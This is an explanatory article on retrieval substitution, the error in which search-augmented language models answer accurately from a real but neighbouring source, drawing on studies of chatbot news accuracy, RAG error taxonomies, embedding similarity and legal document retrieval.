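# Retrieval substitution: when search-augmented models answer from the wrong source

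## What does it mean to answer from the wrong source?

Retrieval substitution is an error made by AI systems that look up documents before answering a question. The system answers from a real document that is close in topic to the one the question needs, and it reports that document's contents accurately. For example, someone might ask for a company's 2024 revenue and receive the 2023 figure, copied correctly from a genuine annual report. Checks for made-up facts and references will usually miss this error because the figure is real and the link works.

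A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to produce text by training on a large body of existing text, and this training stops at a cutoff date. To answer questions about later events, or about documents that were not in the training text, developers add a search step that fetches documents before the model writes its answer. The model then writes with those documents in its input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

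### From question to cited answer

Google explains to developers how its Gemini models use search to answer questions, with "Who won the euro 2024?" as the example. The model first decides whether a search would help. If so, it rewords the question as one or more search queries, in this case "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The search engine returns a ranked list of results, and the model writes an answer from them. The answer includes citations, each linking a span of text, marked by its start and end character positions, to a web page.

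In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who use Claude, the same loop can run several times, with one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. In the basic version, every result goes into the model's context window, the text available to it as it writes. In newer versions, the model can first write and run code that filters the results. Anthropic's worked example asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", finds the Wikipedia article, and answers with a date and a birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan, citing a short extract from the article. The extract includes the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader can't confirm the birthplace from the extract alone. Apart from filtering, neither company lists a separate step that checks whether the page is about the thing the user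 asked about, so any such judgement happens while the model reads and writes.

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2026) built a system for searching a company's own files that follows a pattern common in industry. To prepare the files, the system cuts each document into passages, short pieces that it stores and retrieves as units. An embedding model turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The retriever ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's and selects the closest. A second model, the reranker, reads the query together with these candidates and reorders them. The best few go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. If the right passage is lost at any step, the generator works from the remaining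 passages, which are usually on the same topic because they were selected for their similarity to the query.

### A question about Indian sailors

In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots questions about the day's BBC reporting (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). One Hindi question, from 9 February, was "What percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian?" The options were five, seven, ten, twelve and fifteen percent. BBC Hindi had reported seven. OpenAI's GPT-5 replied in Hindi that Indians make up about ten percent, citing the site Sagar Sandesh, and chose ten.

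Suzgun and colleagues publish the question, the reply and the citation, but not the search query or the list of results, so the steps in between have to be inferred. On their account, the search ranked English-language material on shipping above the BBC Hindi article. The Indian share in those English sources was 10–12%, and the model answered from them. Its command of Hindi was not the problem. Its answer matched a real source, but that source did not contain the figure needed to answer the question.

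Ten percent may not have been wrong, despite the score, because the question names no publisher or method of counting. News On AIR's *India becomes world's second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026) cites a July 2026 report from the shipping bodies BIMCO and ICS that puts India's share at 12.16%, compared with 5.2% in 2015 and only modestly more in 2021. Deccan Chronicle's *India Emerges As World's Second-largest Supplier Of Seafarers* (2026) breaks the same total down into 13.41% of officers and 11.29% of ratings, the crew below officer rank. Seven, ten and twelve percent may each be right for some year and some definition of a mariner.

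Suzgun and colleagues partly allow for this. They gave credit for an answer from any source that supported the article's figure, and they do not claim that a chatbot should have found the BBC page in particular. Someone who wanted a rough idea of India's share might be content with ten percent, but someone checking a claim in that day's news would have come away with the wrong number. GPT-5's one-line reply did not give a year or indicate that sources disagree.

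### Telling it apart from other faults

Retrieval substitution means answering a question from a neighbouring source as if that source answered it. A neighbouring source is a real document close in topic to the one needed, but about a different entity, period, scope, version or event. People often call this "hallucination", but they use the same word for several other faults. These faults differ in where the mismatch between question, source and sentence occurs.

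| Fault | Is the source real? | Does the sentence match the source? | Does the source match the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval substitution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invented fact | Usually, if the answer cites one | No | Often |
| Invented source | No | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |
| Correct source misread | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct answer, useless citation | Yes | No | Usually not |

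The system that Leung and colleagues built invented a fact when it wrote that a hospital patient, K. Mendoza, had a history of Parkinson's disease. The correct summary was that Mendoza had been generally healthy before the symptoms began. In another case, the system misread a correct source when comparing how much two companies had cut their liabilities. It reported $50 million for one company instead of $30 million because it added two numbers that it should have kept separate.

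An invented source is sometimes obvious. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) relay a 2024 report of a legal research tool that cited cases from 2025. To illustrate a useless citation, they pair the true statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage with a reference to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning.

A checker can catch an invented source by looking it up. Comparing the sentence with the cited text will catch the misreading, the useless citation and most invented facts. Retrieval substitution passes both tests. Only the last column distinguishes it, and to fill in that column, a checker has to know what the question needed, which may not appear in the answer or its source. The entry can also be a matter of degree, as the sailors example shows. A "no" in that column doesn't make the answer false, because an answer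 from last year's report is still correct if the figure has not changed.

### Kinds of neighbour

A source can sit next to the right one in several ways. Apart from the drug example, these cases come from Suzgun and colleagues.

- Entity: a clinical answer presents evidence about drug Y as evidence about drug X, the failure that Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, describe.
- Date or version: asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the flooded Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, GPT-5 used reports of 50,000, probably an earlier count, where BBC Arabic had about 180,000.
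- Scope: a figure for crude oil imports takes the place of the figure for all imports.
- Speaker: a question asks for the Heritage Foundation's estimate of how much of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House has carried out, but the 53% in the news came from the Center for Progressive Reform. (The researchers planted this mix-up on purpose.)
- Language: English material on shipping stands in for an article in Hindi.
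- A similar event: asked about the army contract of Nihad Ganiyev, an Azerbaijani on Russia's side in the war, GPT-5 used a story about Azerbaijanis detained in Chechnya, and answered "driver" where BBC Russian had "grenadier".

The kinds overlap. The sailors belong under language, but the English figures also differed from BBC Hindi's in scope and date.

The error has no widely accepted name. Suzgun and colleagues use "source divergence" for cases where a system retrieves a relevant source whose details differ from those the question is based on. Caruzzo and colleagues' "deceptive grounding" is narrower and covers only evidence credited to the wrong entity, or entity-attribution failure. Magesh and colleagues call a correct legal answer "misgrounded" if it cites an inapplicable source or misinterprets the one it cites, so the term includes misreading but excludes wrong answers. Outside law,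 "misgrounding" can be used broadly for resting a claim on a source that does not support it as an answer to the question asked. Retrieval substitution is then one form of misgrounding. Because these terms cover different errors, a rate measured for one cannot be used as a rate for another.

### Its place among RAG errors

Leung and colleagues sort the errors of RAG systems into sixteen types, grouped by the stage that causes them: splitting documents into passages, retrieval, reranking, and generation. They tested their own system on two question sets, DragonBall, which covers documents in finance, law and medicine, and CLAPnq, which covers Wikipedia articles. An automatic grader marked the system's answers wrong on 832 of the 3,108 English DragonBall questions, about 27%.

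None of the sixteen types exactly matches retrieval substitution, but four of them include parts of it. "Low relevance" is a retrieval error. The system was asked for the year of a company's corporate governance report, received many passages from the report but none with its date, and offered 2018 and 2021, years that the passages discussed. "Low precision" arises in reranking. When asked where a firm called Retail Emporium trades its shares, the system answered the New York Stock Exchange because highly ranked but irrelevant passages mentioned New York. "Abstention failure" is a generation error in which the model answers when it should have declined. The system had passages about 2018 but none about fundraising, and replied that a company had raised no money in December 2018.

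"Contextual misalignment", also a generation error, comes closest in wording. The response is factual and draws on related material but does not address the query. In the example, a user asks for the facts of M. Harris's crimes and is told instead that the court found Harris guilty of homicide and imposed a life sentence. Anyone who compares that answer with the question can see that it misses the point. By contrast, the question about the sailors called for a percentage and GPT-5 gave one, so the mismatch was not visible in the answer itself.

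An automatic classifier gave one of these four labels, as its most frequent verdict, to 59 of the 832 wrong answers, or 7%. This is not a reliable rate of retrieval substitution, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on the type of error only 40.3% of the time. It also probably put some substitutions under "missed retrieval", the largest category with 229 cases, which covers any failure to fetch the needed passage, whatever the model did next. In one example from that category, about fundraising by Vanguard Media Group and Energex, the top passages all covered only one of the two companies. The system gave Vanguard's $200 million purchase of a studio as a financing activity, but the right answer was that Vanguard had raised $100 million.

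It is also difficult to decide which stage to blame for an error. Leung and colleagues checked 406 of the wrong answers by hand, confirmed 377 as errors, and attributed each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. They attributed 161 to retrieval and 93 to generation. The automatic classifier, which first checks whether the generator had enough information to answer, attributed 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation. Blaming the earliest stage helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it hides the generator's part in retrieval substitution. When the search returns a neighbouring passage and the generator uses it, the error counts only against retrieval, even though the generator could have replied that the passage did not answer the question.

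## How often do chatbots answer news questions from a neighbouring story?

Suzgun and colleagues attributed 490 of the 12,600 answers that the six chatbots gave in February 2026 (3.9%) to source divergence, the closest of their error categories to retrieval substitution. The figure depends on how they wrote and scored the questions, and on the language models they used to label the errors.

### The test

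From 9 to 22 February, an automated system collected the top fifteen articles each day from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the stories are not translations of an English feed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions a day for each service, in that service's language, 2,100 in total. Each question gave the day's date, asked for a concrete detail such as a figure or a name, and offered five possible answers.

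The wrong options included figures close to the correct one, statements credited to the wrong person, and numbers for only part of a group. A chatbot that found a related article instead of the right one would therefore usually choose a wrong option, which makes the test good at detecting retrieval substitution. All six chatbots received the questions on the same day through their companies' APIs, and each used its own company's live search.

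To see how much the options helped, the researchers asked questions from a later day, 6 April, both with and without them. Three language models graded the free answers. Each chatbot's scores for that day come from the study's project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues. The ranges in the last column show how much the three graders differed.

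| Chatbot | Multiple choice, 14 days | Multiple choice, 6 April | Free response, 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 92.7% | 78.0–78.7% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 92.7% | 78.7–79.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 97% | 82–86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 93.3% | 75.3–76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 81.3% | 64.7–66.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 69.3% | 45.3–47.3% |

Across the fourteen days, the chatbots averaged 88.1% accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written itself, but its lead over Grok 4 was smaller than the one-point advantage the researchers think it could have gained from writing them. How often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited at least one web page in 97.8% of its responses and Gemini 3 Pro in only 84.7%.

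On 6 April, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them. The researchers report that the chatbots finished in the same order either way, but in their figures Claude ranked second with options and fourth without. (Gemini 3 Pro's scores cover only 100 of the 150 questions.) The graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, so some of the drop may come from chatbots admitting they had no answer rather than from extra substitution.

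The options can also show a chatbot that it has the wrong source. When GPT-5 found reports of 50,000 people evacuated from Ksar el-Kebir, that number was not on the list, and it chose 10,000 anyway. In an ordinary chat, there is no list to check against. Open questions also allow more kinds of mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error of any kind.

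### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

Three language models read the wrong answers and gave each one of eight labels.

| Label | What it covers | Errors | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | Found little or nothing relevant | 581 | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Source divergence | Used a relevant source with different details | 490 | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Answer formatting | Found the right information but garbled the response | 137 | 9.2% | 1.1% |
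| Inference override | Preferred its own reasoning or beliefs to the source | 123 | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Entity misbinding | Credited a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Reading comprehension | Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Temporal misalignment | Confused periods or gave old information | 27 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Qualifier binding | Lost a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

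Retrieval substitution does not correspond exactly to one row. In discussing retrieval failure, Suzgun and colleagues describe Russian cases in which the chatbot found a different article about the same person or topic and answered from that. Counting every retrieval failure as substitution would raise its share of all answers from 3.9% to 8.5%, but in many of those failures the search probably found nothing useful. Some cases of entity misbinding and temporal misalignment may also be substitution. The count leaves out every answer taken from a neighbouring source that happened to agree with the BBC, because the researchers scored those as correct.

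The labels are rough. All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. In the remaining 141 cases each judge chose a different label, and a fixed order of priority decided which one to use. The researchers have not yet compared the labels with human ones, which is a gap given how poorly Leung and colleagues' classifier matched human annotators. The paper is also inconsistent about which models were the judges. It lists GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in one place, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in another.

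### Three ways to miss the source

The researchers define "evidence binding" as tying an answer to the specific statement, in the specific source, that the question requires. They manually reviewed the cases of source divergence and found that binding failed in three ways.

The first is a change of language, as with the Indian sailors. The second is a mismatch of scope, in which the source covers the right topic but the wrong period, group or level of detail. For example, a chatbot might give the number of men playing cricket when the question asks for men and women together. The third concerns quotations. When asked what a particular speaker said, a chatbot without the article reconstructs an answer from general knowledge of the subject. This form doesn't fit retrieval substitution well, since the answer may come from the model's memory rather than a neighbouring source.

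A question from 20 February about how much US tariff revenue had reached "last year" shows the mismatch of scope. The BBC had reported $240 billion, but Gemini 3 Pro chose $320 billion. In one of its sources, $320 billion was the customs and excise duties collected by November, and in another it was an annualised rate. Gemini's reply also mentioned the expected figure, as a Yale Budget Lab estimate of $240 billion a year, but rejected it on the grounds that only the $320 billion appeared in its sources as a total.

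Grok 4 did much the same with a question from BBC Afrique about Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida. The question was about the size of the land grant she administered from 1813, which was 2.02 hectares, or five acres, according to the article. Grok's reply mentioned a five-acre grant from that year but then chose 141 hectares, the size of a second grant she received for her part in a rebellion.

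### Is the search at fault, or the reading?

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck. Retrieval failure and source divergence make up 71.5% of the errors, and the researchers say a chatbot that finds the right source almost always extracts the right answer. The tariff and land-grant cases are hard to reconcile with this, because the search found the right detail in both.

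When the researchers also ran the English questions with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, on a test where guessing would score 20%. Grok 4 lost the most, 46 percentage points, and GPT-5 the least, 31. Chatbots clearly need search to answer questions about the day's news. But this comparison doesn't show whether the errors that remain with search on come from the pages it returned or from how the model used them. The labels don't show this either, because a response includes only the pages the model cited, not everything its search returned. If a model found the right page but used a neighbouring story instead, its search can appear to have failed. The researchers partly concede this, noting that the model itself words the queries and selects the sources.

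Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, separated retrieval failures from failures that occur after retrieval. They used 144 English questions about facts that change over days or weeks. Whenever a system failed, they checked whether its search results contained the evidence it needed. They then reran the model with only the right documents and, if it succeeded, reran it with those documents mixed in with everything else the search had found. A model that succeeds on the first rerun but fails on the second has been distracted by the other pages. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest systems they tested, more failures occurred after retrieval than during it, and most of those later failures were due to distraction.

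In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models a fixed set of documents instead of live search. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the right documents and 64.6% when the set also contained outdated ones. The score fell to 55.6% when the researchers mixed in pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. The sets were about the same size and length, so the drop seems to come from the kind of document.

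The two studies used very different questions. Hu and colleagues chose hard ones, including some that their original writers had revised until leading models consistently failed. The BBC questions were often about local events, and the right article may be hard to find for a village incident covered mainly in Hindi. Retrieval could well be a bigger problem than reasoning for such questions, but a smaller one for widely covered facts. The BBC test therefore can't show that the problem is "retrieval, not reasoning" for search-augmented models in general.

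### The Hindi gap

Every chatbot did worst on Hindi. Accuracy there averaged 79.3%, against 88.9–91.3% for the other five services, and individual Hindi scores ranged from 90.0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 54.6% for GPT-4o mini. The gap remained when GPT-4o mini was excluded. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the error rate for the other chatbots as about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere. Source divergence accounted for 38.5% of the Hindi errors, or about 8% of all Hindi answers, which is twice the overall rate.

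The researchers attribute both the gap and the error about the sailors to Hindi searches returning English pages. English Wikipedia was the site that chatbots cited most often for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. Aaj Tak, the most-cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi, had 2.2%. The runs without search also suggest that search is the problem. With search off, the chatbots scored near 60% on Hindi questions, no worse than on English ones, but turning it on improved their Hindi scores less than their English scores, with GPT-5 gaining only 15 points in Hindi.

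Reliance on English pages can't fully explain the Hindi gap, however. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together supplied 5.4% of citations, more than twice the share of RBC, the leading Russian-language outlet, yet accuracy in Russian was 89.9%. Part of the Hindi gap comes from the choice of stories. BBC Hindi runs more stories on local affairs, transport and education, which chatbots handle worse in every language. The gap was smaller when similar stories were compared, but it remained.

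The location of the test may also matter. All the queries came from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so someone asking in India might see more Hindi pages. Repeating the test from Indian servers would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out. Suzgun and colleagues list several possible causes, including how models phrase their queries, but do not choose between them.

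### Was the BBC's answer the right one?

Most of the questions printed in the paper, including the one about the sailors, do not name the BBC. A different figure is also defensible for at least one other question. The BBC gave the television drama *Dawson's Creek* an average audience of "about six million". Grok 4 averaged the seasons listed on Wikipedia, got 4.95 million, and was marked wrong for choosing five million. The researchers say a careful model might reasonably refine the published number in this case.

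Another question asked how many people had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl "according to the report", without saying which report. The official answer was the BBC's figure of 125 million, but Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, which several outlets had published. Gemini's reply also gave an average audience of 124.9 million for the game and 128.2 million for the show, the latter based on data from the ratings company Nielsen. If those numbers are right, the official answer was itself a neighbouring figure, because it gave the audience for the game instead of the show.

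It's unclear how many of the 490 cases are of this kind. Suzgun and colleagues call the effect of such questions on overall accuracy "bounded but not negligible" and plan a closer check. Asking on the day of publication at least protected them from a problem Hu and colleagues found in older question sets, where most of the faulty reference answers had gone out of date.

Access to the BBC's own pages was uneven too. The BBC uses robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated visitors may fetch, to keep AI companies out, and it has threatened legal action over copying. Grok 4 cited a BBC page in 28.5% of its responses, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9%, Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1% and GPT-5 in 0.2%, while Claude and GPT-4o mini never did. The Gemini figures may be too low, because many Gemini citations are redirect links that the researchers could not trace automatically. A chatbot that can't open the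 original article has to rely on another outlet every time, so companies that respect the BBC's wishes are at a disadvantage in this test. The disadvantage is not decisive, since Claude scored 90.4% without citing the BBC.

There is also no human score for comparison, because the researchers found it impractical to have people answer the same questions in real time. We therefore don't know whether a person with a search engine and a few minutes would answer from a neighbouring story more or less often than 3.9% of the time.

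### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news they ask about. To imitate this, the researchers took English questions from four days and changed one fact in each. They also added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer". One question said that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe had died, and asked about the group of six survivors. One option was the article's description of the nine victims as six friends and three mountain guides. A chatbot that chose it would be applying a real report about the victims to the survivors.

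Four chatbots answered 100 of these questions each. Guessing would score 16.7%.

| Chatbot | Score on normal questions | Score on altered questions | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Detecting a false premise and scoring well did not go together, and Suzgun and colleagues treat them as partly separate abilities. In their interpretation, Grok 4's search often recovered the correct facts even when the model did not detect the false premise, while Claude detected it but then failed to find the right answer.

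The scoring is another possible explanation. A chatbot got the point only if it abstained, which in practice meant choosing the sixth option. If it explained on the Project 2025 question that the 53% figure was not the Heritage Foundation's, but then selected 53%, it would be counted as noticing the mistake and answering wrongly. The person asking would still have learned what they needed to know. Claude and Gemini could have lost some of their points this way. Grok may have scored high partly because it readily chose the sixth option when nothing it found supported the other five. The paper does not separate these possibilities.

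One question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 answered badly whichever man the question meant, because it gave the son's name, citing the son's Wikipedia page, and did not mention that the son was alive.

The researchers invented these mistakes, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often real users would be misled. Evidence on false stories already in circulation is mixed. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. But Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a Gemini model using fake news articles as evidence for a false claim about King Charles.

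### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the BBC test on the successors to its six chatbots. In 2026, Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its first report on this work, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes several models that presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. That is a mismatch of scope, but such an answer could come from a model's memory as well as from a retrieved source.

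In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on facts that had changed since its training. Luna is the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Using its own live search, it correctly answered 93.5% of the open questions that it didn't decline. This score isn't comparable with those in the BBC test, because Luna's questions all concerned a known change and had no options to choose from.

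Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, relying on the short extracts in the list of results. When Walters and colleagues asked it on 8 August whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, and received 18 results. It opened none of them and said he was, citing an old article on the site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

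Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six set-ups of openly available models the same list of search results for each question. Every list included a page with the current answer. The models' answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when they opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when they opened a page and cited it. The researchers did not control when the models opened a page, so harder questions might account for some of the difference. In a separate check on 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right page in the list, and none when the researchers put the page into its input.

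## Why does search return a document next to the right one?

Search ranks documents by how well they match a query, and a document can match very well while being about the wrong person, product or year. This happens partly because of the ranking method and partly because of earlier steps, where a system splits documents into passages, rewords the user's question, or fails to collect a page.

### Ranking by similarity

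Retrievers commonly compare an embedding model's lists of numbers, or vectors, by their cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths. For a query q and a passage p, the formula is:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in p and adding up the results. The bottom is the length of q times the length of p, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1, and two vectors that point the same way score 1.

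Suppose someone asks "Does drug X damage the kidneys?" and each vector has only three numbers. The first measures how much a text is about kidney damage, and the second how much it is about dosing. The third is positive if the text is about drug X and negative if it is about drug Y. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have such simple meanings.

| Text | Kidney damage | Dosing | Drug | Cosine with the question |
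|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question about drug X | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Passage on drug Y and the kidneys | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.89 |
| Passage on dosing drug X, with one sentence on the kidneys | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

All three vectors have length √18, so the bottom of the fraction is always 18. The top is 16 + 1 − 1 = 16 for the passage on drug Y and 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 for the passage on drug X, which gives scores of 0.89 and 0.50. The passage on drug Y therefore ranks first, although only the passage on drug X contains the answer. Changing the drug lowered the score by 0.11, while changing the main topic lowered it by 0.50. A passage devoted to drug X and the kidneys would have scored close to 1 and ranked above both. The error is most likely when no such passage exists, or when the answer is in a text about something else.

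Real models also tend to give too little weight to which entity a text is about. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) attributes this to their training, which rewards them for placing related texts close together rather than for keeping different entities apart. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) tried to use embeddings to recognise when two names meant the same scientific entity. No model it tested could match the synonyms without also matching names of different things.

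Embedding models can also give names too much weight. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared a story about a man called Alejandro with the same story using different names, and with a story that kept the name Alejandro but had the opposite meaning. Most of the embedding models gave the story with the opposite meaning a higher similarity score. Developers therefore can't assume that a name has a fixed weight in the ranking.

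A retriever set to return five passages will return five even if none of them is relevant. A minimum score may not keep out the wrong ones, because a wrong text on the right topic can score nearly as high as a right one. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared what language models wrote about people with correct reference descriptions. Answers from models that recognised the person had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference, while answers from models that did not, including wholly invented biographies, averaged 0.80. The two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. The study used the same measure as search but applied it to answers rather than retrieved passages, so it is only indirect evidence about search.

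Web search engines rank pages by cosine similarity and other factors, such as a site's reputation and a page's age. These other factors can push a wrong page up as easily as a right one.

### Shared and rare names

When two people share a name, even a ranking that gives names plenty of weight can put the wrong person's page first. Chen (2023), in *Factuality and Large Language Models*, studied this with AmbER sets, groups of Wikipedia entities with the same name. One set contains Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the musician. Every question includes a detail that fits only one member of the set, but a retriever called BLINK still ranked the president's page first for a question about the musician.

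Retrievers were about four times as likely to rank a namesake's page above the right one when the question was about a lesser-known bearer of the name rather than a better-known one. The difference in accuracy tended to grow with the gap in popularity. People picked the right page almost every time. Language models of the time answered nearly as well as people when given the right page, so most of the errors came from the search.

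The retrievers in that study are now old, but newer ones still miss simple details. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested how well embedding models match short queries to captions. All of them made mistakes on fine-grained details, including models with seven or eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Larger models were not reliably better, and in one family a model with 0.1 billion parameters beat one with 1.5 billion.

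The same study tested BM25, a keyword search method that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 did better than embeddings on queries about particular entities and much worse on abstract ones. An unusual company name is a strong signal for keyword search, but if the query is about "Abe Lincoln", only its other words can help distinguish the musician from the president.

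*With Argus Eyes* (2026) proposes a way to find in advance which entities a retriever tends to miss. For each entity, the method finds related entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and uses their descriptions as stand-in queries. If the original entity rarely appears in the results, it is probably a blind spot.

### Passages cut off from their documents

A name can help the ranking only if it is in the text that the retriever compares with the query. A contract may name the parties on its first page and then call them "the Disclosing Party" and "the Recipient" from then on. When a system splits that contract into passages, most of them don't show whose contract it is.

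*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this leads a retriever to the wrong document. It uses LegalBench-RAG, which tests retrieval separately from answer writing. The benchmark covers general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and the privacy policies of mobile apps, and it records exactly which text answers each question. The paper's basic system cut the documents into passages of about 500 characters and ranked them by cosine similarity.

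Document-level retrieval mismatch is the share of retrieved passages that come from the wrong document. It was over 95% in a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements.

One question was whether Evelozcity's NDA allows the recipient to develop similar information independently. The basic system's top result was the title of an NDA from a different company, ROI Corporation. That title matched the kind of document in the question. The clause that answers the question is in Evelozcity's agreement, but it doesn't include the phrase "non-disclosure agreement", the company's name, or anything else showing that it came from Evelozcity.

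The 95% figure refers to retrieved passages, and part of it may be unavoidable. The researchers retrieved between 1 and 64 passages for each question. If an agreement yields only 20 passages, at least 44 of 64 have to come from other documents, however good the ranking is. No language model wrote answers in this study, so the figure does not measure how often a user would have received an answer from the wrong contract. Some of those answers would have been correct anyway, since many NDAs contain the same clauses.

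### Adding a summary to every passage

To fix this, Reuter and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write a summary of about 150 characters for each document. The system then put that summary at the start of every passage from the document before computing the passage's vector. The summary of Evelozcity's agreement named the company and said the agreement protected information shared at a meeting. With the summary attached, the search ranked the right clause first.

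The summaries roughly halved the mismatch across a wide range of settings. The researchers also tried adding keyword search, hoping it would match company names in the question with the same names in the summaries. The results in the table all use summaries and are averaged over all four collections and all lengths of result list.

| Weight given to keyword search | Passages from the wrong document | Share of retrieved text that was relevant | Share of relevant text found |
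|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.3% | 11.0% | 41.8% |
| 25% | 19.1% | 10.6% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 18.5% | 9.5% | 41.5% |
| 75% | 18.2% | 8.2% | 36.6% |

Adding keyword search slightly improved the choice of document but mostly worsened the choice of passage within it. The summaries contain many names to match, but the body of a contract has few distinctive words. The researchers therefore used only embeddings.

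Even with summaries, nearly one passage in five came from the wrong document, and the problem remained especially bad for NDAs and privacy policies. The system also found less than half of the relevant text on average. When passages were lengthened to 800 characters, the share from the wrong document rose to 35.0%, perhaps because the summary was then a smaller part of the text. Doubling the summary's length lowered that share only to 29.7%.

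Reuter and colleagues expected more detailed summaries to improve retrieval. With two legal experts, they wrote instructions for summaries that focused on each agreement's distinctive details, such as its parties, duration and governing law. The experts thought these summaries were better for telling contracts apart, but retrieval did not improve. For the Evelozcity question, the system found the right agreement but returned its opening boilerplate instead of the relevant clause. The researchers suggest that a dense summary may obscure the passage it is attached to, or that a small embedding model can't fit both into one vector.

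The tests covered only English documents, mostly from common-law countries, and included no legislation or case law. *StrucChunk* (2026) takes a related approach to legal texts by writing each document's structure into its passages. Developers often store this information separately as metadata, which general-purpose embedding models ignore.

### Near-identical documents and versions

The legal experts who worked with Reuter and colleagues thought retrieval did so badly on NDAs because the agreements share standard wording. Two NDAs may differ only in the names of the parties and a few dates, so their passages get very similar vectors.

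Annual reports and successive versions of a policy are even harder to tell apart because their names also match. A company's 2023 and 2024 reports may share headings and much of their text, and a passage from the middle of either may not mention the year. For example, Leung and colleagues' system retrieved many passages from a governance report, but none gave the report's date. A summary can help only if it includes the detail that differs. Evelozcity's summary had no date, so it would not distinguish two agreements the company had signed in different years.

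### Reworded queries

The retriever often does not receive the user's own words. The model may first turn the question into a shorter query, as in Google's example about Euro 2024, and it can drop a qualifier when it does. Suppose a user asks what the maximum dose of drug X for children was before its label changed in 2025, and the model searches for "drug X maximum dose children". The search will probably return the current label, which is a good result for that query. The generator still has the original question in its input, but it may have no older label to answer from.

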